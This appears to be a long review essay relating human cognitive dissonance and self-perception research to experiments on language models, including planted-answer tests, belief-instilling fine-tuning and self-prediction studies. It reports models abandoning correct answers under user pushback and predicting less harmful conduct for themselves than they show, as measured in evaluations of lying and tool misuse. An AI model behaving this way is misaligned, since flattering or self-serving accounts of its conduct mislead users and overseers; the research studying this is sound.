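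The 12 pilots that Lehr and colleagues describe suggest that the choice effect depends on details of the procedure. In the first, choice lowered the leadership rating from 2.88 to 2.10 after hostile essays but had no significant effect after favourable ones. Most of the pilots supported the paper's conclusions, but a few, particularly those with weaker wording, did not clearly show an effect of choice.

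### The objection that any essay would do

*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) argued that the results can be explained without an analogue of a self. A language model produces each word from the text already in its context window, which is the text it can take into account. An essay praising Putin is part of that text, so it can make later praise more likely whether the model or someone else wrote it.

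They repeated the first experiment three times, varying the essay's direction. GPT-4o either wrote the essay, as in the original, or received it in the user's message. The first repeat used the ordinary chat interface, the second used OpenAI's API, and the third used a single block of text in which labels assigned the essay to the model or the user. The ratings moved in the essay's direction in every condition of all three experiments.

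This is good evidence that a model can shift towards an essay without having written it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' stated beliefs shifted after they read or researched political material. Their behaviour shifted less, and less consistently, so a model that changes its rating of Putin may not act differently towards him.

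But Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first experiment, which did not compare choice with no choice. Even if an essay has some effect whoever wrote it, the size of that effect could still depend on who wrote it and whether the model was offered a choice. Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that context might explain part of the shift, since GPT-4o also changed its ratings when it had no choice. They based their claim about a self on the additional shift when it was given a choice.

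Cummins and colleagues give two answers to that claim. The first is that every effect in a language model, including any effect of the word "choose", works through its context window, so "context" is not a rival explanation that an experiment could rule out. The second is that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output, and nothing shows that this change was special. The first answer is correct, but it doesn't identify which features of the context matter. The second is stronger, because to meet it Lehr and colleagues would have to show that the idea of choosing had the effect, rather than some other difference between the prompts.

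In their reply, Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated the model as human. They point out that they had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and that their results are not a sign of sentience. They also say that new data "invalidate" the evidence against them. The abstract does not describe the new experiment or give any numbers, so it does not settle whether authorship matters.

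Lehr and colleagues treat sensitivity to choice as a sign of humanlike selfhood, but choice made no difference to students' attitudes in the 2024 replication. GPT-4o may instead have learned the textbook account of dissonance, in which people who choose freely change their minds more. Its prompts followed the typical wording of published dissonance experiments, which are probably well represented in its training data. This explanation is speculative, but it would explain why the model matches the theory better than people do.

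### Separating authorship, content and choice

The choice and no-choice prompts differed in several ways. The no-choice prompt contained an insistent order and asked for one verdict on Putin. The choice prompt mentioned both possible verdicts, explained which essays the researchers lacked, and presented writing one of them as a way to help. Any of these differences might have affected the later ratings, even if the model did not represent itself as having chosen.

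Experiments on models can separate these factors more cleanly than experiments on people, because a researcher can edit the conversation. Suppose GPT-4o writes a favourable essay under orders. The researcher can copy it word for word into a second conversation, directly after the choice prompt, and label it as the model's own answer. The two conversations then contain the same essay, and no rating of essay quality is necessary. In two more conversations, the same essay comes from another person, to whom the researchers had given either the order or the choice. The main explanations predict different results:

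| What causes the larger shift | Essay labelled as the model's | Same essay labelled as another person's |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the essays | Choice adds nothing | Choice adds nothing |
| The wording of the choice prompt | Choice adds to the shift | Choice adds to the shift |
| The model's treating the choice as its own | Choice adds to the shift | Choice adds nothing |

The choice and no-choice prompts should also match in length, politeness and how clearly they show which essay the researchers want. Another version could test the word "choose" by itself by assigning the essay's position but letting the model choose the title. If that also enlarged the shift, the word would affect the result even when the choice had nothing to do with Putin.

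The researcher has to decide which essay appears in the conversation and vary only what the model reads about how it came to be written. If the model could choose its position freely, conversations in which GPT-4o happened to lean towards Putin would produce both more favourable essays and higher ratings, even if writing had no effect. Chen and Risen identified this problem in the free-choice experiments on people.

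### The same answer attributed to different sources

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, isolated one part of this problem, the effect of attributing an opinion to a particular source. They recorded eight models' usual answers to 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). They then presented each dilemma again and told the model that it, the user or another AI had earlier given one of the other six answers. This earlier answer was invented, so the model had neither given it nor written any argument for it.

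For most of the models, Wang and Koch could read the probability of each of the seven answers directly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they estimated it from 20 sampled responses. They counted a model as "committed" if the planted answer became more probable than its usual one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. Suppose a model's usual answer is 6 and the planted answer is 4. If the probabilities afterwards are 25 per cent for 6, 30 per cent for 4 and 45 per cent for 5, the model counts as committed to 4, although its most likely answer is 5.

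| Model | Committed when the answer was "its own" (%) | The user's (%) | Another AI's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Phi-4 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41 | 13 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 12 | 7 |

GPT-4o treated the same number very differently depending on whom the label attributed it to. Cummins and colleagues had argued that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, since both end up in the same context window. Wang and Koch's result counts against the general form of that claim. But it is not evidence that writing has an effect, because the model had written nothing and a single false sentence about the number's source was enough to produce the difference.

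Wang and Koch also tried a line that named no source on 20 of the dilemmas: "An earlier response to this question was: X." GPT-4o committed in 11 per cent of these trials, against 81 per cent when the line attributed the answer to GPT-4o itself, though the second figure comes from only 31 trials. They then tested parts of the wording separately. Across the four models in this test, the effect came from the word "your" and not from the opening phrase "Note that". GPT-4o was an exception and showed the full effect only when the line included both. It committed in 24 per cent of trials with "your" alone and in 13 per cent with "Note that" alone. This supports the warning by Cummins and colleagues about small changes of wording.

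Attributing the supposed answer to the model itself rather than to another AI made a difference of only 5 percentage points in GPT-5.4, compared with 74 in GPT-4o. When the line instead read "Consider position X when answering", GPT-5.4 committed in 85 per cent of trials and GPT-4o in 76 per cent, so the newer model did not ignore such lines in general. Wang and Koch suggest that training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, may be why GPT-5.4 gave little weight to a statement about its own past.

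The division between old and new models is not entirely clear, because Wang and Koch group Phi-4 with the older models in their experiment on how distant an opinion is but with the newer ones here. They also acknowledge that their newer models tend to be more capable, so either age or capability could explain the change. The experiments on Putin essays used GPT-4o, which is unusually sensitive to claims about its own earlier answers, so the results may not hold for later models.

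In a follow-up, Wang and Koch added an argument for the model's usual answer. In seven of the models, between 26 and 47 per cent of the commitments survived it, and in Qwen-2.5, 86 per cent did. They compare this to how people defend a position they have committed to. However, the follow-up was a separate conversation that repeated the planted line, so the model was weighing that line against a counterargument in the same prompt rather than defending something it had said before. The line's original advantage had also disappeared. For GPT-4o, about 24 per cent of commitments survived whether the answer was attributed to the model, the user or another AI.

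Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, did roughly the reverse. They had four models each write a claim that contradicted the model's own opinion on a health question, then presented the claim as coming from an outside source, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The models shifted more towards exaggerated or overly absolute claims than towards clearly false ones. A model can therefore shift towards its own words even when the prompt credits them to someone else. Qi and Lerman did not test crediting the claim to the model itself, so their results do not show whether that would have increased the shift.

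### Dissonance as a set of instructions

An essay or a false label might change a model's answers without any process that resembles dissonance. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues deliberately built such processes in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026). They had Gemma 2, an open model from Google, play characters with invented personalities and memories in simulated versions of classic experiments. They turned each theory of attitude change into a series of questions that the model had to answer before its character acted.

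For Festinger's theory, the program has the model summarise the character's situation, identify three relevant attitudes and three relevant beliefs, and look for contradictions among these and the character's behaviour. If the model finds an important contradiction, the program records that the character feels discomfort. The model then proposes three ways to resolve it, such as changing an attitude or planning a different action, and selects the most plausible. The program saves the result as a thought in the character's memory, where it can influence what the character does next. The version for Aronson's theory counts only contradictions that threaten the character's view of itself as moral or competent. The version for Bem's theory has the model answer three questions about the character instead of looking for contradictions.

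All three versions reproduced the expected attitude changes in Brehm's product-choice experiment, the boring-task experiment, and a 1975 experiment in which people expected to eat a worm. They also reproduced the smaller changes that occur when people first affirm an important value. A "Minimal" character, which used Gemma 2 without any of these questions, did not change its attitude in any of the experiments.

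The bare model's failure and GPT-4o's large shifts came from very different tasks, so they may not conflict. GPT-4o wrote 600 words about Putin and then rated him. In the simulated boring-task experiment, a character called Priya is offered $5 to tell a short lie. The lie puts much less one-sided text into the context than an essay does, and Priya's memory of the task remains there too. Gemma 2 is also a different model from GPT-4o. The results are therefore compatible with GPT-4o responding mainly to the text of its essays, although Matyas and colleagues did not test this.

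The successful simulations also don't show that language models have a natural drive for consistency. The program instructed the model to search for contradictions and resolve them, and the researchers adjusted the scenarios by hand until the characters reliably produced the known results. For example, every character at first began in a café before going to the laboratory. This created unwanted dissonance in characters whose personalities didn't suit a public place, so the researchers let each character start somewhere appropriate. Matyas and colleagues see this tuning as part of the method, because it reveals conditions that the original theories left unstated. Tuning helps make a vague theory precise, but a simulation tuned towards a known result is weak evidence for the theory behind it. All three theories produced the expected results, so their success does not show which one best describes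 people.

### From a conversation to the weights

All these shifts are context effects, so the essay stops having any influence when the user opens a new conversation. Lehr and colleagues relied on this when they treated each conversation as a new participant, which they could not have done with a person who had already written an essay.

Some products save text between conversations, which lets a context effect last longer. Lehr and colleagues left ChatGPT's memory feature on in their first pilots, but it caused problems in the third pilot and they turned it off for the main experiments. The saved thoughts in the simulations by Matyas and colleagues work similarly. In both cases the influence lasts only as long as the program keeps supplying the saved text.

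Lehr and colleagues also turned off a ChatGPT setting called "improve the model for everyone", which allows OpenAI to use conversations for training. Training is the step that could make such a shift permanent. Take the earlier example of a user whose sister has written a bad novel. Suppose a model recommends candour in 60 per cent of its answers, but in 80 per cent if it has just written an essay in praise of honesty. A developer saves a large number of answers, of which a share *w* came after such an essay, then removes the essays and fine-tunes the model on what remains. If the model learns to imitate this data exactly, its new rate of candour will be:

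new rate = *w* × 80% + (1 − *w*) × 60%

If 30 per cent of the answers followed an essay, the new rate is 66 per cent. The model would now recommend candour more often even in conversations without an essay.

The shift lasts only if the essays lean mostly one way and the developer leaves them out of the training examples. If the essays stay in, the model mainly learns to be candid after an essay on honesty, as it already was. If another 30 per cent of the answers came after essays in praise of tact, and those essays had lowered the rate of candid answers to 40 per cent, the two influences would cancel out and the new rate would be 60 per cent, the same as before.

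Developers already use this method on purpose. *SIGMA*, for example, left the document that had guided the model's answers out of the training examples. The same omission could happen by accident in a self-training loop, though this is an inference, since none of the experiments on Putin essays or planted answers included training. A model that has just argued for candour might score a candid answer higher than it otherwise would. Preference optimization would then train the model on the resulting pair of answers, without the argument that produced the preference.

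## How people and models infer attitudes from conduct

Dissonance theory attributes attitude change to discomfort. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he set out in a 1967 article and a longer 1972 chapter, instead proposes that people can infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. In his example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread replies that he must, because he is always eating it, and his wife could give the same answer on the same evidence.

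Bem argued that people infer their attitudes from their own conduct to the extent that their inner cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret. A man with toothache, for example, does not need to notice that he is holding his jaw to know that he is in pain. Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin tested this claim in 1981 with people whose attitudes to being an environmentalist were either well or poorly defined. A questionnaire reminded some of them of things they had done for the environment and others of things they had done against it. Those with poorly defined attitudes then described themselves in line with the reminders, while those with well-defined attitudes hardly changed.

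Self-perception theory is easier to apply to language models than dissonance theory because it doesn't require them to feel anything. It does require a model to treat its own conduct as evidence about itself, and recent experiments give some idea of whether models can do this.

### Bem's observers

Bem's main evidence came from people who judged dissonance experiments from the outside. In his version of the $1 and $20 experiment, students listened to a recording of a man enthusiastically praising the boring tasks. Bem told some of them that the man had received $1 and others $20, then asked how much the man had really enjoyed the tasks, on the original scale from −5 to +5. The average estimate was +0.52 for $1 and −1.96 for $20. The students who told the lie in the 1959 experiment had given average ratings of +1.35 and −0.05. Bem's observers gave lower numbers, but they also associated the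 smaller payment with more enjoyment, even though they had told no lie that could trouble them.

Inference alone can produce the pattern, but the students who lied may have produced it through a different process. Similarly, a man who hits his thumb with a hammer swears because it hurts, even though a bystander could predict the swearing without feeling any pain.

Russell Jones and colleagues raised a further difficulty in 1968. People who write an essay against their own view presumably know what that view was, but observers who were also told it no longer reproduced the results. Bem and Keith McConnell replied in 1970 that the writers may no longer know their earlier view. Students whose attitudes had changed after they wrote an essay misremembered their earlier attitudes as close to their new ones.

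In *Attitude change and attitude attribution* (1973), Bobby Calder, Michael Ross and Chester Insko had each observer sit in the room while a partner performed a dull task and then praised it insincerely. The observer then estimated how much the partner had enjoyed the task. Payment, choice and consequences affected these estimates in much the same way as they affected the partners' own ratings. But observers thought that partners with a high degree of choice had enjoyed the task least. Bem's theory predicts the opposite, since praise that nobody demanded should seem more sincere.

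### The inference as a calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can express the inference that Bem described:

P(likes the task | praises it) = P(praises it | likes it) × P(likes it) / P(praises it)

Suppose an observer thinks a man is as likely to like a task as not. A man who likes it would praise it 80 per cent of the time, and a man who does not would praise it 20 per cent of the time. The overall probability of praise is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. After hearing the man praise the task, the observer should put the probability that he likes it at 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 80 per cent.

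The starting probability reflects Bem's condition about inner cues. If the man remembers being thoroughly bored, he might start with only a 5 per cent probability that he likes the task. The same praise then raises it to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 per cent, so he would still conclude that he dislikes it. Circumstances affect the other two numbers, which are the probabilities that he would praise the task if he liked it and if he disliked it. If a payment were large enough to make anyone praise the task, his praise would not be evidence of his attitude.

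The formula describes a change in what someone believes about an attitude, not in the attitude itself. Becoming 80 per cent sure that a colleague likes a task does not change the colleague's attitude. But people who reach the same conclusion about themselves may act on it, for example by volunteering for the task again.

### The pill experiment and the division of territory

Self-perception and dissonance theories often predict the same attitude change, so researchers looked for a case in which only discomfort would matter. They relied on the fact that people can misidentify the source of their arousal. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, illustrates this with a study of men who had just crossed a frightening suspension bridge. These men were more likely than other men to phone the woman who had interviewed them, and the study's researchers concluded that they had mistaken the effect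 of the bridge for attraction.

*Dissonance and the pill* (Zanna and Cooper, 1974), the experiment described earlier, applied the idea to essay writing with 77 male first-year students. Students who could blame the pill for their tension changed their attitudes little. Others were told the pill would relax them. When these students had high choice about writing the essay, they changed their attitudes the most, presumably because they attributed the tension they still felt to the essay. With low choice, the pill made little difference.

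Bem's theory does not easily explain this result, because a student's belief about a pill is not evidence of whether his essay was sincere. If he had used his tension as evidence, his attitude should also have changed in the other direction, since feeling tense while arguing for a policy, when he could not blame the pill, gave him reason to conclude that he disliked the policy. The experiment supports the view that discomfort is one cause of attitude change, though the 2024 replication has since cast doubt on the effect of choice that the experiment relied on.

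Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) that self-perception explains attitude change when people argue for a position they find acceptable, even if they would not choose it, and that dissonance explains it when they argue for a position they reject. Someone who favours a small tax rise, for example, might find a moderate one acceptable and a huge one unacceptable. The researchers gave some participants something else to blame for any discomfort. This prevented attitude change among those who had argued for a position they rejected, but those who had argued for an acceptable one changed anyway, as expected if discomfort played no part.

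Under this division, self-perception is probably the better human comparison for the experiments with essays about Vladimir Putin, since GPT-4o had no firm position for the essays to contradict. The comparison does not show that the model inferred anything about itself.

### Cushman's case for rationalization

Besides inferring attitudes they already had, people also rationalize. After acting, they construct beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable, and then adopt them. In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argued that this can be a useful way to update beliefs, even though the new reasons did not cause the act.

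Cushman begins with the fact that much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, not deliberate reasoning. These processes hold information from evolution, past rewards or other people's experience, but a person cannot consult it when planning. Rationalization makes some of it available. Suppose a woman always crosses the road to avoid a neighbour's dog, out of a habit that began with incidents she has forgotten. If she decides that she must think the dog dangerous, she can use that belief in ways the habit does not allow, such as warning a visitor with a small child. The belief is probably true, even though it may not be why she crossed the road.

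Cushman's argument assumes that the act came from a process that carried good information. A student who praises a dull task because an experimenter asked him to learns nothing about the task by praising it. Cushman can reply that a generally useful process will sometimes go wrong, particularly in experiments designed to make it do so. His account has more trouble explaining Steele and Liu's finding that people who write an essay against their own views change their attitudes less if they then affirm an unrelated value. If people are extracting information from what they did, the affirmation should not matter, because it gives them no information about the essay's subject. The effect makes more sense if they change their attitudes to protect a favourable view of themselves.

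The same condition would apply to a model that trains on its own answers. Answers selected by an outside test carry information from that test, but if the model has only repeated a tendency, training strengthens the tendency without new evidence that it is a good one. Cushman was writing about people, so extending the argument to models is an inference.

### Training models on the reactions that follow from a belief

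Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested something like Bem's inference, although they took their prediction from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a core belief about the self shapes people's immediate reactions, what they notice, how they explain events, and whether they try. Wu and colleagues trained language models on the reactions alone and looked for changes in the rest. In Bem's terms, they tested whether training on samples of conduct would produce the general attitude that could explain them.

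Wu and colleagues used six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and at most 1.2 per cent of the reactions contained a word that named the belief. The researchers fine-tuned a separate version of each model on each set of reactions.

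Wu and colleagues then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for each belief. Nine clinically trained raters who did not have the answer key matched 79.5 per cent of the replies to the intended belief. The researchers took a model's choice to be the reply to which it assigned the highest average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), so the models wrote nothing during the test.

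The main analysis used five kinds of question that the training had not covered: general statements about the self, rules for living, ways of coping, what the person notices or remembers, and explanations of events. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. The table shows the rise in choices of the trained belief, averaged over the six beliefs. The last column shows the trained belief's share of all choices with the same positive or negative tone. This share would be 33.3 per cent if training had changed only the tone.

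| Model | Rise on untrained kinds of question (points) | Rise on the trained kind (points) | Share of choices with the same tone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9 | 23.6 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 23.6 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.9 | 23.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4 | 15.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 26.4 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.4 | 18.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 27.8 | 47.8 |
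| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.4 | 27.8 | 46.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 17.8 | 20.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.1 | 16.7 | 51.0 |

All ten models shifted towards the trained belief on all five kinds of question they had not been trained on. The shifts were largest, at 19 to 32 points, for general statements about the self and rules for living, but the models still chose the trained belief only 31 to 41 per cent of the time. Training on "unlovable" was less specific than the rest and raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

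### Simpler explanations

Fine-tuning might have caused the shift regardless of what the replies expressed. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. In all 18 comparisons, the version trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral version did.

The models might also have been matching words. None of the 576 replies in the questionnaire appeared in the training data, and 1.7 per cent shared a run of five words with it. Similarity mattered in Llama-3.1-8B, where the shift was 39 points for the third of questions whose replies most resembled the training data, but still 15 points for the third whose replies resembled it least. Training on only the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to guess gave a shift of 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the easier half.

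A generally gloomier or more cheerful tone explained part of the change, but the trained belief had about twice as much weight in a statistical comparison of all ten models. The versions were not broadly misaligned. At most 0.1 per cent of their answers to a standard set of open questions were misaligned, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 per cent for models trained on harmful advice.

Wu and colleagues also measured how likely each reply was after the prompt "Say something." and subtracted this from its questionnaire score. The shift in Llama-3.1-8B then fell to 6.1 points and was no longer larger for the trained belief than for others with the same tone. Most of the effect therefore came from the model becoming more likely to produce sentences of a certain kind, whatever the situation. A person who feels incapable may also say so unprompted, but this result makes the questionnaire weaker evidence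 that the models applied a belief to each situation.

### Answering "I don't know"

Behaviour on unrelated tasks gives better evidence, because the models could not do well on them by favouring familiar sentences. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" to the options for 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They predicted beforehand that the incapable and capable versions would differ most.

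Wu and colleagues ran the test on five sets of trained models, three from Llama-3.1-8B and one each from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The incapable versions gave "I don't know" a probability 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points higher than the capable versions. Without that option, both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the difference did not come from what they knew. On questions that both versions got right without the option, the incapable version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as the capable one to choose "I don't know" when it was available. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the probability was 20.3 per cent for the incapable version and 3.6 per cent for the capable one.

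The model had not simply learned to say "I don't know" from the training replies. The phrase occurred in 4 of the 343 replies for "incapable" and in 5 of those for "worthless", though the "worthless" training had a smaller effect on this task. Each ratio compares two trained versions, so it is unclear how much the incapable training raised the use of the phrase and how much the capable training lowered it.

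As predicted, models trained on "worthless" were also less likely in all five sets to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment, than models trained on "worthy". The difference ranged from 6.9 to 15.3 points. The unlovable and lovable versions did not behave in a clearly distinct way, and several measures changed with the tone of the training regardless of which belief it expressed. Contrary to prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often in a negotiation.

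Putting the belief in the prompt, with no training, reproduced 14 of 16 behavioural effects, so a belief can evidently influence these tasks through context alone. Training made the influence last without the prompt. When the trained models received an ordinary assistant's instructions or none at all, 44 to 88 per cent of the questionnaire shift remained.

### Own replies and another person's thoughts

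If the models had learned about themselves from their own conduct, the same sentences should have less effect when they describe someone else. To test this, Wu and colleagues presented the sentences in four ways: as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows the shift, in percentage points, on kinds of question the models were not trained on.

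| Model | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Own thought record | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The model's own replies had the largest effect in all three models. Sam's thoughts had 75 to 81 per cent of that effect, more than the thought record, which was also in the first person. The effect apparently depended on the model producing the sentences as its own turn in the conversation, rather than on the word "I". This is uncertain, because the four formats also differed in other ways.

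The learned beliefs also extended to other people, so a model that came to treat itself as incapable treated others as incapable too. Within each training format, models' judgments of themselves, of Sam and of Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training data, shifted by similar amounts. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed somewhat more in their judgments of Sam, and models trained on their own replies changed more in their judgments of themselves.

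Something similar can happen in people. Noah Goldstein and Robert Cialdini (2007) led participants to feel that their identity overlapped with another person's, for example by telling them falsely that their brainwaves matched. The participants then took on attributes that the other person's actions implied. They needed that sense of shared identity, whereas the models generalized from Sam without it. This suggests that training changed how the models respond in general, including how they answer questions about themselves.

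The experiment also differs from self-training because GPT-4o wrote the replies, each set from a single belief. A model's own output would usually be more mixed. When Wu and colleagues replaced part of Llama-3.1-8B's training data with replies from other negative beliefs, the effect became less specific than when they used neutral replies. Self-training should therefore have its clearest effect of this kind when the model's answers already lean one way or the selection rule makes them do so.

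### Whether models know their own conduct better than an observer does

Bem's theory says that people with weak inner cues have no advantage over an informed observer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested almost exactly this claim in language models, though they did not present it as a test of Bem. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, and then asked the models to predict their own behaviour in each situation. In the flattery test, a model had to predict, for each of many school and university subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

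Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual rates, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's actual rates.

| Information in the question | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
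|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage in either case. The average behaviour of the other models, measured without asking any model for a description, was a much better predictor (+0.53). Larger models from leading companies were not detectably better at describing themselves, and where they did improve, they improved about as much at describing AI agents in general.

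The models behaved differently from one another in ways they could have known about themselves, though much more in some tests than in others. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to individual models in a test of factual knowledge, where all models found the same subjects hard. In tests of whether an agent follows company policy, the figure was up to about 97 per cent.

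The models' answers did change when the question was about them, mainly in their own favour. They predicted less harmful conduct for themselves than for AI agents in general, with a gap of 15 percentage points when they had only a description. A model asked "would you" often stated a policy and predicted a rate of exactly zero, but it was more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general.

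A model normally has no access to its earlier conversations, so it has no conduct to observe, and these answers were not really self-perception. Blandfort and Pawar came closer to the situation Bem described when they showed each model part of the record of its own measured behaviour and asked it to predict the rest. This raised the correlation to +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 from the same record.

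A further comparison suggests that the analyst may have done better because it was better at reading records. Six models each read their own records and those of the other five. Their predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.24 when the record was their own and 0.25 when it was another model's. So the models were in the position of Bem's observers, with the record as their only useful evidence. As with Bem's students, equal accuracy does not prove that the process was the same in both cases. But a model with useful inner cues should have predicted its own behaviour better, and these models did not.

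### Learning to acknowledge circumstances

Bem's observer also has to separate conduct that reveals an attitude from conduct that circumstances explain. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) draw the comparison with Bem themselves in *Did the Model Use That?*. They gave models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked the models whether they had relied on it. To check, they removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. If a model had given the suggested answer but now gave it at most once, they concluded that the suggestion had influenced it.

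Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged the influence of a suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71 per cent, but also claimed to have relied on the suggestion in 65 per cent of the cases where it made no difference. Models thus often fail to recognize an outside cause even when it is in the same conversation.

Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy considerably by fine-tuning the models on their own answers, after correcting the statements at the end of those answers to match the results of the removal test. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing would score 0.50. The corrections came from comparing answers across several conversations, evidence that a model does not have when it answers once.

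### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They measured how often each model answered "yes" to different kinds of question about its attitudes and conduct, then fine-tuned it to state those rates. They tested each model on 40 categories they had left out of training, asking it to predict how much more often it affirmed a behaviour when "yes" was the affirming answer than when "no" was.

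| Model | Correlation with own gap before training | Correlation with own gap after training | Change in the gap itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at describing themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were describing. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model trained this way partly describes the model it used to be. Their figures clearly support this only for Qwen, whose predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). For Llama, which changed the most, the figures as labelled show a higher correlation with the new behaviour (0.93) than with the old (0.74). This may be because Llama's behaviour moved towards what it had learned to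 say about itself, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

The improvement was also narrow and did not carry over consistently to the nine evaluations. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but its ability to describe its behaviour across situations barely changed. They suggest that a model already computes its next answer while processing a prompt, so training only needs to teach it to report that answer. How often a model behaves a certain way across many situations is not available in the same way at any one moment.

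### Why fine-tuned models can describe what they have learned

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to prefer risky options in economic choices, using data that never described the preference. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model called itself bold. A model trained to write insecure code, again using data that never described the behavior, could report that its code was insecure.

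The two findings are better explained by a difference in what the researchers measured than by the distinction between one prompt and many. Betley and colleagues asked whether a model could report the overall direction of a strong tendency, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked whether it could predict in which situations a tendency would be stronger or weaker. The number of prompts does not reconcile the findings, because a general attitude to risk also concerns many situations.

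Suppose one model takes the risky option in 90, 80 and 70 per cent of choices about money, travel and health respectively, and another does so in 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If the first always gives its rate as 80 per cent and the second as 20 per cent, their answers correctly show which model takes more risks. Both would still score zero in Blandfort and Pawar's test, because neither model's answers vary between money, travel and health.

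The tendencies also had different origins. Betley and colleagues had just trained one into the model with many consistent examples. Most of those that Blandfort and Pawar measured had emerged from ordinary training, which does little to teach a model how it differs from other assistants.

A model's accurate self-description after fine-tuning need not come from observing its conduct. The same change in the weights could make a model both take more risks and call itself bold, without the model inferring one from the other. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, general statements about the self, choices about coping, and judgments of Sam and Jordan all changed together after training on reactions. However, Betley and colleagues found that models could learn different behaviour for different personas and describe each without confusing them, so such changes do not have to spread to every character.

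A combined experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train a model to take risks with money but not with health, then ask it to predict its own choices and an untrained model's in both areas. If it predicted risky choices only for itself and only with money, it would have learned something specific about its own conduct. If it predicted the same risky choices for the untrained model, its accurate self-description would be part of a broader change in how it expects any agent to behave.

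## Whether an outside reason weakens the effect

If a payment, an order or an instruction would have produced an act anyway, the act reveals little about the person who performed it. Under the discounting principle, which the psychologist Harold Kelley set out in the early 1970s, people give less weight to one possible cause of an act when they can see another. Researchers found something similar in language models in 2025. When they added a request for an unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning prompts, the trained model showed less of that behaviour in ordinary use.

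### How much a paid act reveals

Take again the man who praises a dull task. His unpaid praise, four times as likely if he liked the task as if he did not, raised the probability that he liked it from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose someone pays him so well that he would praise it 95 per cent of the time if he liked it and 90 per cent if he did not:

P(likes the task | praises it for pay) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51 per cent

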